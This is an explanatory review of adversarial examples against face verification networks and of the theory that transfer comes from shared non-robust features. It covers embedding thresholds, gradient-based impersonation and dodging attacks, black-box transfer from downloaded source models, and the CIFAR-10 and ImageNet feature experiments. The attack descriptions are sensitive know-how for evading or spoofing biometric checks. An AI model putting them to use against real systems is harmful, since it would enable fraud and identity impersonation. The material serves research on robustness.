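# Non-robust features and the transfer of adversarial examples between face recognition models

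## How face verification works and what an adversarial example is

Face verification means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A phone does it before unlocking, and a border gate does it when comparing a traveller with a passport picture. It is the one-to-one form of face recognition. The one-to-many form, face identification, searches a gallery of faces for one person. Modern systems of both kinds use deep neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) that developers set by training on large collections of labelled faces.

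Like other image models, these networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. In face verification, an adversarial example is a photograph that looks ordinary to most people but that a model matches with a stranger or fails to match with the person in it. The same photograph often works on models its maker never had access to, which researchers call transfer. One explanation is that models rely on non-robust features, patterns that help predict identity but that small pixel changes can reverse. Researchers developed this explanation mostly on pictures of objects, and face models differ from object classifiers in what they compute and in how systems use the result.

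### From photograph to decision

Suppose a customer has sent her bank a photograph of her face and now holds up her phone to log in. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the next steps. A detector finds the face in the new photograph and puts a box around it. An alignment step locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotates and scales the picture until they sit in standard positions. The software crops the face and resizes it, to 112 × 112 pixels in most research models. The survey reports that adding alignment to the model in *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) raised its accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%. These steps, together called preprocessing, also alter any perturbation that an attacker has added to the picture.

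The network then turns the crop into an embedding, a list of numbers: 128 of them in FaceNet, 512 in many later models. The system scales the list so that, as a vector, it has length 1. Every photograph thus becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in 512-dimensional space, and only its direction counts. The enrolled photograph has gone through the same steps and has its own point. If f(x) stands for the normalised embedding of photograph x, the system accepts the customer when

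‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖² < δ

where the left side is the squared distance between the two points and δ is the threshold. The distance runs from 0, for identical embeddings, to 4, for opposite ones.

Many papers use the cosine of the angle between the embeddings instead. For vectors of length 1 the two measures are equivalent, because expanding the square gives distance = 2 − 2 × cosine. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face models, gives a threshold of 1.432 for a public ArcFace model, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.284, or an angle of about 73.5 degrees. In 512 dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so an angle of 73.5 degrees is far from chance. Thresholds differ a good deal between models, so comparing their raw distances is of little use. In the same benchmark the threshold is 1.159 for FaceNet and 1.683 for a small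 network called MobileNet, so a distance of 1.4 is a match under MobileNet and a mismatch under FaceNet.

### Why the model supplies a distance and not a name

An object classifier trained on a thousand categories is usually applied to those same categories. Face models, however, are trained largely on celebrity photographs from the web, so the bank's customer was almost certainly not in the training set. One common set, MS1MV2, has 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, but a model that could only name those people would be of no use to the bank.

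Developers nevertheless often train the network as a classifier, with one output per training identity, and then discard the classification layer. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (Zhong and Deng, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model only extracts embeddings at test time. Developers hope that a network that has learned to separate 85,000 people will also separate people outside its training set. Researchers call this open-set recognition.

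How well a network verifies people outside its training set depends heavily on the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. The standard classification loss (softmax) rewards the network for ranking the correct training identity first. Once the network does that, the loss does little to bring its outputs for one person's photographs closer together. Koutsianos, Mošner and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of the field's losses, in *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification*, that this is not enough for people outside the training set.

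FaceNet dropped the classifier and used a triplet loss. Each training step takes an anchor photograph, a second photograph of the same person and a photograph of someone else. The loss is zero only if the anchor is closer to the photograph of the same person than to the photograph of someone else by a margin of at least 0.2 in squared distance. Most triplets meet this condition early on and then contribute nothing to training, so Schroff and colleagues had to select hard ones during training.

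The margin losses keep the classifier and make its task harder. Each training identity gets a centre on the sphere, and a photograph's score for that identity is the cosine of the angle θ between its embedding and the centre. *CosFace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a fixed amount m from the correct identity's score, making it cos θ − m. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) adds m to the angle itself, making the score cos(θ + m), and an m of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, worked best in its experiments. Under both losses, an embedding has to be well inside its own identity's region before the loss becomes small. In ArcFace training, the angle between a photograph's embedding and its centre starts at around 90 degrees and ends near 30. Developers discard the centres too after training.

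The margin makes a small shift of the embedding near the decision boundary less likely to change the outcome, and Wang and colleagues argued that it therefore makes a model more robust. But an attacker changes pixels, and the loss does not prevent the network from turning a small change of pixels into a large shift of the embedding. Yang and colleagues compared 15 ordinarily trained models and found that the network's architecture mattered more for robustness than its loss, and that ArcFace and CosFace, though accurate, did not substantially improve robustness.

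According to Koutsianos and colleagues, CosFace and ArcFace are still the de facto standard losses in 2026, but the networks trained with them have begun to change. For a decade nearly all were convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. *LVFace* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a vision transformer from ByteDance, trained with a modified CosFace loss on 42.5 million photographs of two million people. The model took first place on the academic track of the MFR-Ongoing leaderboard in March 2025. It scored 98.49% on the overall multi-racial test, narrowly ahead of the best convolutional model in the paper's comparison, which scored 98.16%.

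Researchers in 2026 use both vision transformers and convolutional networks. *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints* (2026) builds on a vision transformer, while *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026), an audit of training data, uses a 50-layer convolutional network with ArcFace at the original margin of 0.5. All 15 openly described models in RobFR and the networks in Zhong and Deng's experiments are convolutional, so the RobFR and Zhong and Deng results may not carry over to the newest systems.

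### Choosing the threshold

A system can wrongly accept a pair of photographs of different people or wrongly reject a pair that shows the same person. The false accept rate is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts at a given threshold δ. Lowering δ reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, so the choice of threshold depends on which error is more harmful.

The most common test for face models is Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Its verification protocol has 6,000 pairs, half showing the same person and half showing different people, so guessing scores 50%. Good models have long scored above 99%. Yang and colleagues chose each model's threshold to maximize its accuracy on LFW, which weighs false accepts and false rejects equally. Zhong and Deng used a stricter threshold, set at a false accept rate of one in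 a thousand.

Deployed systems use even stricter thresholds. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) puts their false match rate at one in a million or lower. An impostor's embedding must come much closer to the victim's to pass a stricter threshold, so a success rate measured at a laboratory threshold probably overstates the danger of impersonation at a border gate. However, a stricter threshold makes it easier for someone to avoid being matched.

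LFW also has too few pairs to set strict thresholds reliably. With 3,000 different-person pairs, a false accept rate of one in a thousand amounts to three wrongly accepted pairs. By the rules of thumb that Dai and colleagues cite, a rate counts as measured only with at least 10 such errors, or 30. They also show that people in the test set often appear in the model's training data, which makes reported open-set accuracy rather better than open-set accuracy in use. An earlier study they cite found 46.93% of LFW identities in the training set MS1MV2. Dai and colleagues tested the same vision transformer on a harder benchmark, IJB-C, before and after removing the people who probably appeared in its training data. Removing them raised the rate of wrongly rejected pairs 3.6-fold at a false accept rate of one in ten thousand and 13.9-fold at one in a million.

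### The discovery of adversarial examples and of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which studied image classification rather than face recognition. They tested networks trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), AlexNet, which classifies everyday objects, and a large network trained on YouTube images. For a given picture and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change of pixels that would make the network output that label. In every case they tried, they found a change that was hard to see, and they called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, whereas adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

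They then gave the altered digits to other networks. To rule out shared training data as the cause, they split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Digits altered just enough to fool a network from the first half caused only 5.9% errors on a network of the same design from the second half, against 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. When they scaled the same perturbations up to a typical size of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size. At this larger size, a network of a different design from the first half failed on 98%. These early experiments therefore already showed transfer, but it depended on the size of the perturbation and on how much the two models had in common. The larger perturbation corresponds to about 25 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, well above what face papers now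 allow.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely among normal inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued for a simpler cause, which is that deep networks behave linearly enough for many tiny input changes to add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves every value by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. When n is in the tens of thousands, this increase can be large even though no single value has changed noticeably. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its positive and negative contributions to the total mostly cancel.

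On this view, adversarial examples transfer because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a perturbation in the same direction causes errors in all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving one deep network's adversarial digits to a linear classifier. When both models erred, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third, much less linear model made the same wrong choice as the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both erred. Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that linearity explained every shared mistake. More than a decade later, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examined theoretically how widespread the weakness is.

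### Impersonation and dodging

A face system has no class label for an attacker to flip, so attacks on it aim at the distance. Let x be the attacker's own photograph, x′ the altered version and xʳ the reference photograph that the system will compare it with. Yang and colleagues distinguish two goals:

- **Impersonation:** xʳ shows someone else, and the attacker makes the distance between f(x′) and f(xʳ) as small as possible. The attack succeeds once the distance falls below δ.
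- **Dodging:** xʳ shows the attacker, who makes the same distance as large as possible. The attack succeeds once the distance reaches δ.

In both cases x′ must stay within a perturbation budget ε of x. Most face papers count the budget per pixel. A colour pixel consists of three values between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. With ε = 8 a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and with ε = 10 anywhere from 110 to 130, which is a shift of 3 or 4% of the full range. The attacker may shift all 37,632 values of a 112 × 112 crop at once, each in its own direction. (Some papers limit the square root of the summed squared changes instead, the ℓ2 norm, which permits a large change in a few pixels if the rest hardly move.)

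To decide whether to raise or lower each of the 37,632 values, the attacker computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which the distance would change if that value increased slightly. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a network's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every value by ε in a single step. For dodging, it raises the values whose increase would raise the distance and lowers the rest. For impersonation, it does the opposite. Since the gradient is accurate only close to the current picture, later attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each and clip any change that exceeds the budget. Zhong and Deng's basic attack, for example, moves each value by 1 at a time and takes about 13 steps at ε = 10.

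The usual measure of such an attack is its success rate, the share of test pairs on which the system's verdict is wrong after the change. Zhong and Deng paired 100 source photographs with 100 targets, for 10,000 impersonation attempts, and used only pairs that the system had originally judged to be different people. Yang and colleagues' formula counts every wrong verdict, including those the model would have reached without an attack. This barely affects the success rate for a model that is right 99.5% of the time, but it can overstate the attack's success when a model's accuracy on unaltered images is poor.

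All of this requires a gradient, which the attacker needs the model's weights to compute. An attacker who knows the weights and everything else about the target model has white-box access, and Zhong and Deng put success rates in that setting at almost 100%. Commercial services do not publish their weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker can sometimes send many queries and learn from the answers, though the target's operator may notice the traffic. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a source model, perhaps one downloaded from the internet, and submit the altered photograph to the target. Zhong and Deng allow a single submission per pair and no queries, so the attack depends on the two models reacting to the same pixels in the same way.

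## The theory of predictive features that small changes can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples transfer because separately trained models learn many of the same non-robust features. Their theory covers classifiers that choose between two labels, so it needs some adapting before it applies to pairs of faces.

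### Useful, robust and non-robust features

For a task with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1, such as cat and dog, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function g that turns an input x into a single number. A feature could be a measure of how furry the animal looks or a weighted sum of pixels that no person would pick out. They shift and scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data.

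A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[ y · g(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E stands for the average over the data. The product y · g(x) is positive whenever the sign of the feature agrees with the label, so the average is the correlation between the two. It can't exceed 1.

Now suppose an attacker may add a perturbation u from some allowed set, for instance any change of at most ε per pixel. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

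E[ min over allowed u of y · g(x + u) ] ≥ γ

The attacker knows the label and picks the worst u for each input. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for a ρ clearly above 0 but fails the second for every γ, even γ = 0. Its worst-case correlation is therefore negative, so the attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong label. Robustness depends on the allowed set, so a feature may be robust at ε = 2 and non-robust at ε = 8.

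Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier that outputs the sign of b + Σ w · g(x), where w is the weight of each feature and b is a constant. In the simplest loss they consider, −E[ y · (b + Σ w · g(x)) ], a feature with weight w lowers the loss by w times its usefulness. This loss does not depend on the perturbation u, so two equally useful features lower it equally at the same weight, even if one survives every allowed change and the other survives none. Developers use more complicated losses, but in ordinary training these also depend only on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training instead uses the highest loss that any allowed u can produce on each input, so a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss.

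This does not prove that any particular network relies on non-robust features. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to six commentaries, the same team wrote that some of these features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy model simple enough to work through by hand. Each input is a list of numbers with a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other numbers, say 10,000 of them, are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03 × y and variance 1.

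A single weak number is almost useless for predicting the label, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03 × y, but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that outputs the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that outputs the first number.

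Suppose an attacker then shifts every weak number by 0.06 against the label, a tiny change compared with the standard deviation of 1. The mean of each weak number goes from 0.03 × y to −0.03 × y, so their average ends up three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same shift moves the first number from 1 to 0.94, which does not change its sign.

In terms of the definitions, with each feature scaled to a variance of 1, the toy model looks like this:

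| Feature | Usefulness | Worst case with shifts of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak number | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of the weak numbers | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average is slightly more useful than the first number, but the attacker can reverse it completely. Even the most accurate classifier possible, which weighs all 10,001 numbers optimally, is right 99.95% of the time on unaltered inputs but only about 0.6% of the time under this attack.

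Tsipras and colleagues also proved how training affects a standard linear classifier (a support vector machine) in this setting. Their result requires each weak number to have a mean of at least 0.04 when there are 10,000 weak numbers. Ordinary training gives the classifier a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives every weak number a weight of zero, so the classifier is as accurate as the first number alone, with or without an attack.

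In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) examined linear features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small object photographs. None of the basic patterns was both useful and non-robust, and the fine-grained ones tended to be neither useful nor robust. But when Goh added up many non-robust patterns, with the sign of each chosen to agree with the label, the sum was both useful and non-robust, much like the average in the toy model.

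But Goh also found a second way to meet the definition, which shows a weakness in it. If an irrelevant number with variance 1, which the attacker can move by 2, is added to the first number of the toy model, the scaled sum has a usefulness of 0.64. The attacker can lower this to −0.78 by moving only the irrelevant part. The sum therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although nothing predictive in it is fragile. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition admits such artificial combinations, but argue that their experiments rule these out as the explanation, because a model trained on reversed combinations would not learn to classify normal pictures. Both Goh and Ilyas's team regard finding a definition that excludes these cases as an open problem.

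### A ceiling on robust accuracy

The 0.6% above belongs to one classifier. Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for all of them. Let p be the probability that the first number is right, and let δ be a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs (not, here, the threshold of a face system). Against an attacker who can shift each number by twice the weak mean, robust accuracy is at most

p/(1 − p) × δ

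With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. With 99.9% clean accuracy, the maximum is 1.9%.

Counting the conflicts between the first number and the weak numbers shows why. On unaltered inputs, the first number indicates the wrong label 5% of the time, while the weak numbers are always drawn from the true label's distribution. Following the first number in these conflicts is a mistake, so a classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can follow it in at most a fifth of them. The attack makes the weak numbers look as if they came from the opposite label, which creates the same kind of conflict in the 95% of inputs where the first number is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these conflicts from the natural ones, so it still follows the first number in at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs. In the remaining 5%, both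 the first number and the weak numbers indicate the wrong label.

More training data would not raise this ceiling, because it follows from the distribution. But the ceiling depends on the robust feature being right only 95% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and ordinary training still finds a fragile one. The theorem therefore shows that robustness can reduce accuracy, but only measurements on face models can show by how much it does so in those models.

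### Transfer when models read different features

Tsipras and colleagues pointed out that their toy model also suggests why adversarial examples transfer. Any classifier trained on this distribution will rely on the weak numbers, so shifting all of them against the label fools every such classifier. But an attacker who computes the perturbation on a source model learns only about the numbers the source model uses. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a thought experiment in which two models are trained on independent subsets of the features, and an attack made specifically for one would fail on the other. The toy model can be used to quantify this effect.

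Suppose model A averages a random 5,000 of the weak numbers and ignores the rest. Its average has a standard deviation of 1/√5,000, or 0.0141, so the mean of 0.03 is 2.12 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and A is right 98.3% of the time. A's gradient is zero for every number it ignores, so the attacker shifts only A's 5,000 numbers, each by 0.06 towards the wrong label. If a target model also averages 5,000 weak numbers and shares a fraction s of them with A, the mean of its average, measured towards the correct label, becomes 0.03 − 0.06 × s.

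| Share of the target's features that A also uses | Target's accuracy under the attack |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 0% | 98.3% |

A model that uses a random 5,000 features will share almost exactly half of them with A, and the attack reduces its accuracy to chance. A model that uses the 5,000 features that A does not is unaffected. All of these models are equally accurate on unaltered inputs and equally easy to fool when the attacker has full access to them, so accuracy and fragility are not enough for an attack to transfer, and the models must also use overlapping features.

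A larger perturbation can make up for a small overlap, but not for a complete lack of overlap. If the attacker shifts A's numbers by 0.12 instead of 0.06, the accuracy of the target that shares half of them falls from 50% to 1.7%. This fits the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, in which larger perturbations transferred far more often.

With limited training data, a model also picks up accidental correlations. Among 100 training examples, a number unrelated to the label typically has a correlation of about 0.1 with it by chance, three times the true correlation of a weak number. Tsipras and colleagues note that ordinary training gives weight to these accidental correlations too. A model trained on a separate sample would pick up different ones, so an attack that exploited only the first model's accidental correlations should not transfer.

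### The data's distances and the attacker's

In the toy model, the weak numbers are fragile because someone chose their means to make them so. Ilyas and colleagues asked what makes a direction fragile in a more general setting, where two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the data spread in each direction. The best classifier outputs the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Because it divides by Σ, it in effect measures distance in units of the data's own spread (the Mahalanobis distance). A step of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but two standard deviations where it is 0.05.

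The attacker can move an input only a limited ordinary distance, and the limit is the same in every direction. The attacker therefore does best to move along the narrow directions, where a step that is short in ordinary distance is long by the classifier's measure. In this setting, a non-robust feature is a direction in which the two measures of distance differ.

The first theorem gives the extra loss that an attacker causes when the length of the perturbation has a fixed penalty weight C. Each direction with variance σ adds (Cσ/(Cσ − 1))² − 1 to this loss. With C = 10 and two directions of variance 1, the extra loss is 0.47. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, which have the same total, it is 3.12. For a given total variance, the extra loss is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction. The classifier here knows the true distribution, so its vulnerability doesn't come from overfitting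 or too little data.

The second theorem describes adversarial training for small budgets. (Ilyas and colleagues proved it for a slightly relaxed version of the problem that approaches the original as the number of dimensions grows.) The means stay as they were, and the learned covariance becomes

½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where I is the identity matrix, which represents equal spread in all directions, and λ depends on the budget. Taking λ = 10 as an illustration, a variance of 1.8 becomes 2.0 and a variance of 0.2 becomes 0.37. The classifier divides by these variances, so it becomes about a tenth less sensitive in the wide direction and nearly half as sensitive in the narrow one. It gives up some useful information in exchange for being harder to push. A third theorem shows that, in the worst case over possible means, the gradient of the robust classifier points more directly from one class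 to the other. The team offers this as a reason why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people.

### From shared data to transfer

Ilyas and colleagues argue from shared data to transfer roughly as follows:

1. Pictures of a given kind contain useful, non-robust features.
2. Ordinarily trained models rely on these features.
3. Two models trained on separate samples of such pictures rely on largely the same ones, in similar ways.
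4. An attack computed on one model works by reversing these features.

If the four premises hold, the altered picture also reverses features that the other model uses, and it fools that model if the overlap and the shift are large enough. The last step uses the same kind of arithmetic as the toy model. The premises are empirical, and each could be true of only some pictures and models.

The team built training sets to test whether pictures contain such features and whether models learn them. The team does not claim that every adversarial example works by reversing these features. In their replies, Engstrom and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples come from flaws such as overfitting. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a perturbation manipulates predictive features, and links it to transfer.

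Transfer depends most directly on the premise that separately trained models share their non-robust features, and for simple models some mathematical results support it. In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) studied linear classifiers that separate the same set of training points. They proved that moving a point far enough against its label, along the weight vector of the classifier with the widest margin, carries it across the boundary of every other classifier in the set. They also showed that for two linear classifiers trained on independent samples, a single direction works against both, with high probability, for most of the points in both training sets.

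*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* gives an experimental counterpart. It shifts images of handwritten 3s and 7s along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, without using any model. The accuracy of a linear classifier drops from 98.2% to 39%, that of a deep network from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%. Here the shared weakness clearly comes from the data. The change is partly visible to people, though, since some of the altered digits show a faint trace of the other digit.

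The same work contains a counterexample. On the original 3s and 7s, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two pixels at the centre of each image so that they had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but the quadratic model did. Both models were still easy to fool, but neither model's adversarial examples worked on the other. So models trained on the same inputs and labels can learn different fragile features.

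The evidence for deep networks is mixed. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between detectors of manipulated media depends strongly on what the source and target have in common. A shared backbone (the main body of the network) mattered more under one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more under another. This supports a link between shared data and transfer, but the study did not measure gradients or internal representations, so something other than shared features could explain the link.

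*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input different classifiers are sensitive to under attack. Similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers and consistently positive between adversarially trained ones, and transfer followed the same pattern. This fits poorly with the argument, which is about ordinary models. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) likewise holds that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. In its experiments, adversarial examples made on a robust source model fooled ordinary models of other designs more often than those made on an ordinary source model, though the advantage shrank when the source was too robust. In terms of the toy model, two ordinary networks may share only a modest part of their fragile features.

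Two models may also use the same non-robust feature differently. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) found in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that an adversarial example often leads two models to the same wrong answer, but that even similar models sometimes give different wrong answers. They attribute the different answers to this difference in how models use non-robust features. This matters for impersonation because the attacker needs the target model to mistake the photograph for one particular person.

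Adversarial examples can also transfer for reasons that don't involve non-robust features. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) assumes that a generator turns random numbers into images and proves that two classifiers with few errors must then have some adversarial perturbations in common. Like the theorem of Charles and colleagues, this result shows that shared perturbations exist, but not that an attack computed on one model will find them.

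*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes the shared weakness to how networks represent features internally. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap and interfere with each other, which a perturbation can exploit. In small test models, attacks transferred 98% of the time when correlations in the data led models to arrange their features alike, 33% when the correlations made the arrangements only partly alike, and 5% when the features were uncorrelated. Similar data lead to transfer under this explanation too, so transfer between models with similar training data can't by itself decide between the two explanations.

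### The definitions for pairs of faces

Face verification has no fixed label for a single photograph, so the definitions have to apply to pairs. What follows is an adaptation and not part of the framework of Ilyas and colleagues. Let x be the submitted photograph and xʳ the reference, and let y be +1 if they show the same person and −1 if they don't. A pair feature is a function h(x, xʳ) with mean 0 and variance 1 over equal numbers of both kinds of pair. It is useful if

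E[ y · h(x, xʳ) ] ≥ ρ

and robustly useful if

E[ min over allowed u of y · h(x + u, xʳ) ] ≥ γ

The attacker changes only the submitted photograph, because the system already holds the reference. As before, a non-robust pair feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

This fits how face models decide whether two photographs show the same person. The cosine between two embeddings of length 1 is found by multiplying the two photographs' values at each of the 512 coordinates and adding the products. Each product becomes a pair feature when shifted and scaled. The system compares the sum of the products with a threshold, much as a two-label classifier compares a weighted sum with a constant. Many small changes in the products can therefore add up, as they do in the toy model.

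The condition for robustness averages over two different attacks. The attacker lowers h in same-person pairs (dodging) and raises it in different-person pairs (impersonation). A feature could be easy to disrupt but hard to imitate. Averaging would hide this difference, so it is better to report the worst case for each kind of pair separately.

The pairs should also show people who were not in the training set. If most photographs of one celebrity came from a single agency whose cameras leave a faint colour cast, the cast would help a network pick out that celebrity during training but would help little in judging whether two photographs of a stranger match. Models trained on the same celebrity collection could share such a weakness even if it had nothing to do with faces in general, but the argument of Ilyas and colleagues concerns features that stay useful on new data.

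In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the definitions to other kinds of training by making usefulness depend on the training method. They extracted non-robust features from ordinary classifiers and trained new networks on them. One training method was contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of one picture. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning from non-robust features alone reached 43% of its accuracy with full pictures, compared with 79% for robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of object photographs, the figures were 7% and 78%. Adversarial examples hardly transferred between models trained by different methods.

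Face models fall in between. They learn from identity labels, as ordinary classifiers do, but developers keep only the embedding, and the triplet loss compares photographs directly. The results of Li and colleagues are therefore a reason to test for non-robust features on faces instead of assuming that the findings on object classifiers carry over. They also suggest that adversarial examples should transfer more easily between face models trained with similar losses, such as ArcFace and CosFace, than between models trained in quite different ways.

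## Experiments that separate robust from non-robust features in training data

Tsipras and colleagues chose the distribution in their toy model, so they knew which features were robust. Nobody knows this in advance for photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to pick out the features. They built altered training sets, trained new networks on them in the ordinary way, and tested those networks on normal pictures. If a network does well on this test, the altered set it was trained on must have contained useful information about normal pictures.

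The team used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and a reduced ImageNet, in which they merged about 200 of the original categories into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. They avoided the full ImageNet because adversarial training on it is difficult and takes a lot of computation. Their standard network was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network. They limited the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the reduced ImageNet, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture changes each value by about 2 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

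### Pictures rebuilt from a robust network's features

The team built the robust set by making a new version of every training picture. To make the new version of a ship picture, for example, they fed the original to an adversarially trained network and recorded the activations in the last layer before classification, which are the features the network bases its answer on. They then took another training picture at random, perhaps one of a cat, and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the ship. They labeled the resulting picture "ship".

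Because the starting picture is chosen at random, any patterns in it that the robust network ignores have no connection with the label "ship", so a new network can't learn anything useful from them. This holds only approximately, since it assumes that the gradient steps don't change the ignored patterns. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with the activations of an ordinary network, which produced the non-robust set.

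The results on normal CIFAR-10 test pictures were as follows:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust set makes a new network a good deal more robust, even though the training includes no attacks. The control rules out the rebuilding procedure as the cause. Under attacks of up to 2,500 steps, robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 levelled off at about 48%. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the rebuilt images do not merely encode the weights of one ResNet-50. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that no standard ingredient of training, such as gradient descent or the ResNet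 architecture, makes networks vulnerable on every dataset, because the robust set is a counterexample.

But the new network lacks much of the original network's robustness. At ε = 0.25, it withstood attacks on 77.3% of its own training pictures, 62.5% of unseen pictures rebuilt in the same way, and 48.3% of normal test pictures. Ilyas and colleagues therefore attribute the loss partly to overfitting and partly to the difference between rebuilt and normal pictures, though other researchers explain it differently.

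The pictures in the non-robust set, which served as the control, tend to look like the random pictures they started from, so one labeled "ship" may look like a cat. Training on them still gives 87.7% accuracy on normal pictures. But the experiment did not limit how much each picture could change, so the "ship" could contain some visible traces of a ship.

### Training on labels that look wrong

In the next experiment, the team chose a target class t for each training picture and changed the picture, within the budget, so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would classify it as t. They then added the changed picture to a new training set with the label t. For example, a picture of a dog that the network now classifies as a frog gets the label "frog", although people still see a dog.

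The team built two versions. In the random-label set, they drew t at random for each picture. In the fixed-label set, t is always the next class in the list, so every dog becomes a "frog" and every frog a "horse". New networks trained on these sets had the following accuracy on normal test pictures with correct labels:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
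| Random-label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 categories that the team merged into groups are dog breeds. Unless the team balanced the groups, a model that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Neither relabelled training set encourages that answer, but the CIFAR-10 results are still more reliable evidence.

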